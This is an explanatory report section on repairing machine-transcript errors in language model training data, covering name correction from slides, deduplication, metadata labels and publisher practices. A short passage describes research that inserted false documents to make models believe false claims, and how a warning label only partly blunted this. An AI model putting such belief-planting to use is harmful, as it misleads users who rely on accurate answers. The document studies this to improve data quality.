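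The language model cost about 0.8 cents per clip. With clips of about 15 seconds, that is roughly $1.90 per hour of audio, or $900,000 for the Common Pile's 470,000 hours. If 2% of those hours were about AI, repairing only those would cost about $18,000.

### Correcting names in the text

Sometimes the recording is gone and only the transcript remains. GPT-4o's edits did not improve the basketball transcripts on average, but the model had only the faulty text to work from. Text-only correction can work when the corrector also has a document that contains the right names.

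Trinh, He and Whitehill (2025), in *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision*, used lecture slides to correct names in transcripts. Their dataset has 45 hours of Massachusetts Institute of Technology lectures, including a 17-hour test set from a course on animal behaviour. A program finds the names in Whisper's transcript, then searches the slides for similar-sounding names of the same type. A language model is given these candidates, with the sentences they appear in, and either changes the name or leaves it as it is. In one lecture it changed "zaitz" and "lawrence" to Seitz and Lorenz, two animal behaviour researchers.

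Whisper alone got 32.3% of the words in names wrong. The table shows the error rate after correction.

| What the language model received | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding names from the slides | 22.7% | 22.9% | 24.8% |
| All the text from the slides | 43.4% | 30.6% | 32.6% |
| A summary of the slides | 38.6% | 54.2% | 47.4% |

The best result is a relative reduction of 30%, with no increase in errors on other words. But GPT-4o-mini made the transcripts much worse when it was given all the slide text, possibly because the long prompt caused it to hallucinate. Summaries of the slides made the names less accurate with every model. Someone who wants to use a cited paper to correct a podcast transcript should therefore extract the relevant names first instead of pasting in the whole paper.

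Correction and re-transcription fix different errors. Corrected transcripts from a small version of Whisper had fewer errors in names (29.5%) than uncorrected ones from the large version, but more errors in other words (9.4% compared with 7.0%).

Shapira and colleagues' results for summaries suggest that names are a good place to start if a developer can make only some repairs. Correcting all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs gave better summaries but required many more changes.

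Neither method helps much with a mistaken but plausible "didn't". Slides and show notes rarely contain the exact sentence, so a person or better software has to check the recording to find the error. Comparing transcripts from two ASR systems can help, because passages where they disagree are worth listening to again.

### New names and old correctors

A corrector might replace a new name with an older one from its training data, as in the invented SoftMap example. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens, but the two correction studies show how it could.

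As a comparison, Trinh and colleagues replaced names with random similar-sounding ones from the slides, which turned the anthropologist Margaret Mead into "margaret mit". Their full method got her name right. Ron and colleagues report false corrections in 3.2% of cases, even with their checks. Their lists of players also end with the 2024–25 season, so they would lack a newer player's name and the program might suggest someone else's.

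Whether correction helps overall depends on how many names were wrong to begin with. Suppose a share e of the names is wrong, the corrector fixes a share f of those, and it spoils a share h of the names that were right. It does more good than harm if

e × f > (1 − e) × h

If 12% of AI terms are wrong and the corrector fixes half of them, it can spoil up to 6.8% of the correct ones before it adds more errors than it removes. If better software has already reduced the errors to 2%, the limit falls to 1%. A careless corrector is therefore more likely to make transcripts worse as speech recognition improves.

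The average could also hide the problem, because a corrector may fix many old names while getting new ones wrong. A fair test would use recordings made after the corrector's training data ends, have people write down every name, and report f and h separately for old and new names. Until someone runs this test, a sensible rule is to allow corrections only to names that appear in the episode's own description, slides or cited papers, and to keep the original transcript.

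### Replacing summaries and removing copies

Where a paper and a machine summary cover the same result, a developer can keep the paper and drop the summary. A human-checked transcript is the next best choice, then a recent machine transcript. This order follows from the errors each conversion adds, but no one has trained models on the different versions and compared them. A paper also can't replace comments a guest makes only on a podcast.

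Removing copies is useful because one faulty transcript can appear on several websites, and each copy adds weight to its errors. Deduplication programs often divide documents into short, overlapping word sequences and calculate what share of them two documents have in common:

similarity = sequences in both / sequences in either

This works for exact copies but can fail for two machine transcripts of the same interview. Suppose two ASR systems each get 10% of the words wrong, independently of each other. The chance that both get a particular five-word sequence right is

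(0.9 × 0.9)⁵ ≈ 35%

That gives a similarity of 0.35 / (2 − 0.35), or 21%. Errors cluster in real transcripts, so the figure would be higher, but a filter that removes only documents with at least 80% similarity would probably keep both.

It would be more reliable to match pages by show, episode title, date and guest, then keep the best transcript of each recording. Before discarding the other transcripts, the developer can compare them to find errors, since different systems often make different mistakes. Copies of the same transcript don't help with this because they all contain the same errors.

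Mohri and colleagues don't expect duplicates to change their conclusion that large models don't need filtering. But they measured general performance, and duplicates matter more for a fact that appears in only a few documents.

### Labels

A provenance label for a transcript could be "machine transcript, Whisper large-v3, unchecked". If the label came before the text, the model could learn that strange spellings are common after such labels and avoid them elsewhere. The published experiments mostly use web addresses and quality scores as labels, and none tests a label for machine transcripts.

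Labelling pages with their domain names makes training more efficient. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A model with 1.6 billion parameters then did as well after 160 billion tokens as an ordinary model did after 240 billion. The unlabelled stage was necessary because a model that had always trained with domain names did much worse when given text without them.

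The address in a prompt also affected the model's answers. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site and 53.6% with that of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. But training with addresses still helped when the researchers replaced each one with a meaningless code, so they concluded that the main benefit comes from showing the model which documents belong together.

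A label that only says "transcript" may be too broad to have this benefit. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that web addresses sped up training, while general labels for quality, topic and format didn't. Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond URLs* that more detailed labels can also speed up training.

| Label before each document | Average score on nine tests |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
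| Web address | 47.7% |
| Detailed quality score | 47.3% |
| Rounded quality score | 46.6% |
| Detailed description of topic and format | 47.3% |
| Standard topic and format categories | 46.7% |

The standard categories come from Wettig and colleagues' system, which includes "audio transcript" as a format. Using a web address and a detailed quality score together was no better in the end than using neither. A label that names the show is therefore more promising than a general one, and the web address of a crawled page already provides much of this information without extra labelling.

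Labels can also make a model worse at handling short prompts. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained models on sequences of symbols from artificial grammars, half of them with labels that described the grammar. Given the first five symbols and no label, a model trained without labels completed 81% of the sequences correctly, while one trained with the fullest labels completed none. With 25 symbols, the two did about equally well. The labelled models seem to have relied on the labels and learned less about how to recognise a grammar from a short extract. The effect may be smaller with real language, but developers should test labelled models on short questions.

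None of this shows that a label makes a model less likely to learn an error. The most direct evidence comes from Slocum and colleagues, who put a warning at the top of each of their false documents saying that someone had inserted the document to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened the effect of absurd claims but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even though the models easily identified the documents as false when asked about them directly. A label such as "machine transcript" is a much milder warning, and most of the errors it would cover are plausible.

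Labels may work better when other training text shows what they mean, as with the reliability tags in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. That effect was small but grew as the tags became a more consistent sign of accuracy. A transcript label would be an inconsistent sign of error, because most of the words in a machine transcript are right.

Labels can still help developers find the source of a mistake. *DebugLM* (2026) trains a model to name the dataset behind each answer. If a model confused two AI methods, the named dataset could show whether it had learned the error from podcast transcripts. The test used only five datasets, and a separate small classifier could identify an answer's dataset 98% of the time without any labels in training. Finding one faulty episode among thousands would be much harder.

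### Adding accurate documents

Another option is to leave the transcripts in and add better text. Only this treatment can supply a fact that no existing document states correctly. Tice and colleagues found that added documents changed models' behaviour. Slocum and colleagues found that added documents changed models' factual answers, and that larger models learned the new claims at least as well as smaller ones. Neither study tried to correct errors from transcripts.

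Adding correct text can require a lot of it, however. In the niche-term example, reducing the share of wrong mentions to 5% would take about 2,020 additional correct ones, while transcribing the recordings again with a list reduces it to below 1% without adding any text. Whoever writes the corrections also has to know what is wrong. If a language model writes the new documents, it may overstate the findings as a summarizer would.

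As a side effect of concentrated training on one subject, some of Slocum and colleagues' models brought up the added fact when answering distantly related questions. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced this, and starting each document with a special marker reduced it further. Adding documents therefore makes most sense for a new method with very little written about it, and a clear explanation by the inventors would be better than thousands of machine-written ones.

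### What publishers can do

The people who publish a talk or podcast can fix many of these problems more easily than a developer can, because they know who spoke and what they discussed. Slides are especially useful. In Trinh and colleagues' test course, about 66% of the words in spoken names also appeared on the slides. Podcasts rarely have slides, but the episode page can list the guests and the models, datasets and papers mentioned.

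The same list makes it easy to check the transcript. If a name from the list never appears in the text, the software has probably misspelled it or left it out. A producer can search for ten or twenty names in a few minutes and listen again to the passages where the missing ones should be.

Publishers can also keep the speakers' names in the transcript, link to the paper under discussion, and state which software made the transcript and whether a person has checked it. The safest place for this information is an ordinary sentence at the top of the page, since corpus builders may delete bracketed notes. If a joke or thought experiment would sound alarming out of context, publishers can add a short sentence next to it explaining what the speaker meant. Keeping the recording online matters too, because future software can only correct a mistranscribed "didn't" from the original audio.

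### Matching errors to treatments

| Error | Best-supported treatment | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong name or technical term, recording available | Transcribe again with a short, checked list | Measured on basketball commentary by Ron and colleagues |
| Wrong name, recording lost | Correct it from similar-sounding names in slides or notes | Measured on lectures by Trinh and colleagues |
| Same term wrong every time | Add the term to the software's prompt | Observed in lectures by Furst and Venkateshwaran, without an error rate |
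| Loops and stock phrases | Skip silence, limit repetition, delete what remains | Measured on lectures and on speech with added noise |
| Plausible wrong word, such as "didn't" | Transcribe again with better software and check disagreements by ear | Better software makes fewer errors overall; no separate test |
| Missing or wrong speaker | Use the publisher's speaker names | Inferred |
| Overstated or invented claim in a summary | Replace the summary with the paper or a checked transcript | Inferred from comparisons of summaries with their sources |
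| One error copied across many pages | Keep the best version of each recording | Inferred from experiments on repetition |
| Unknown origin | Keep the web address as a label | Measured for training speed by Gao and colleagues, not for accuracy |
| Little correct text about a new method | Keep and repair the transcripts, and add an accurate explanation | Inferred from experiments with synthetic documents |
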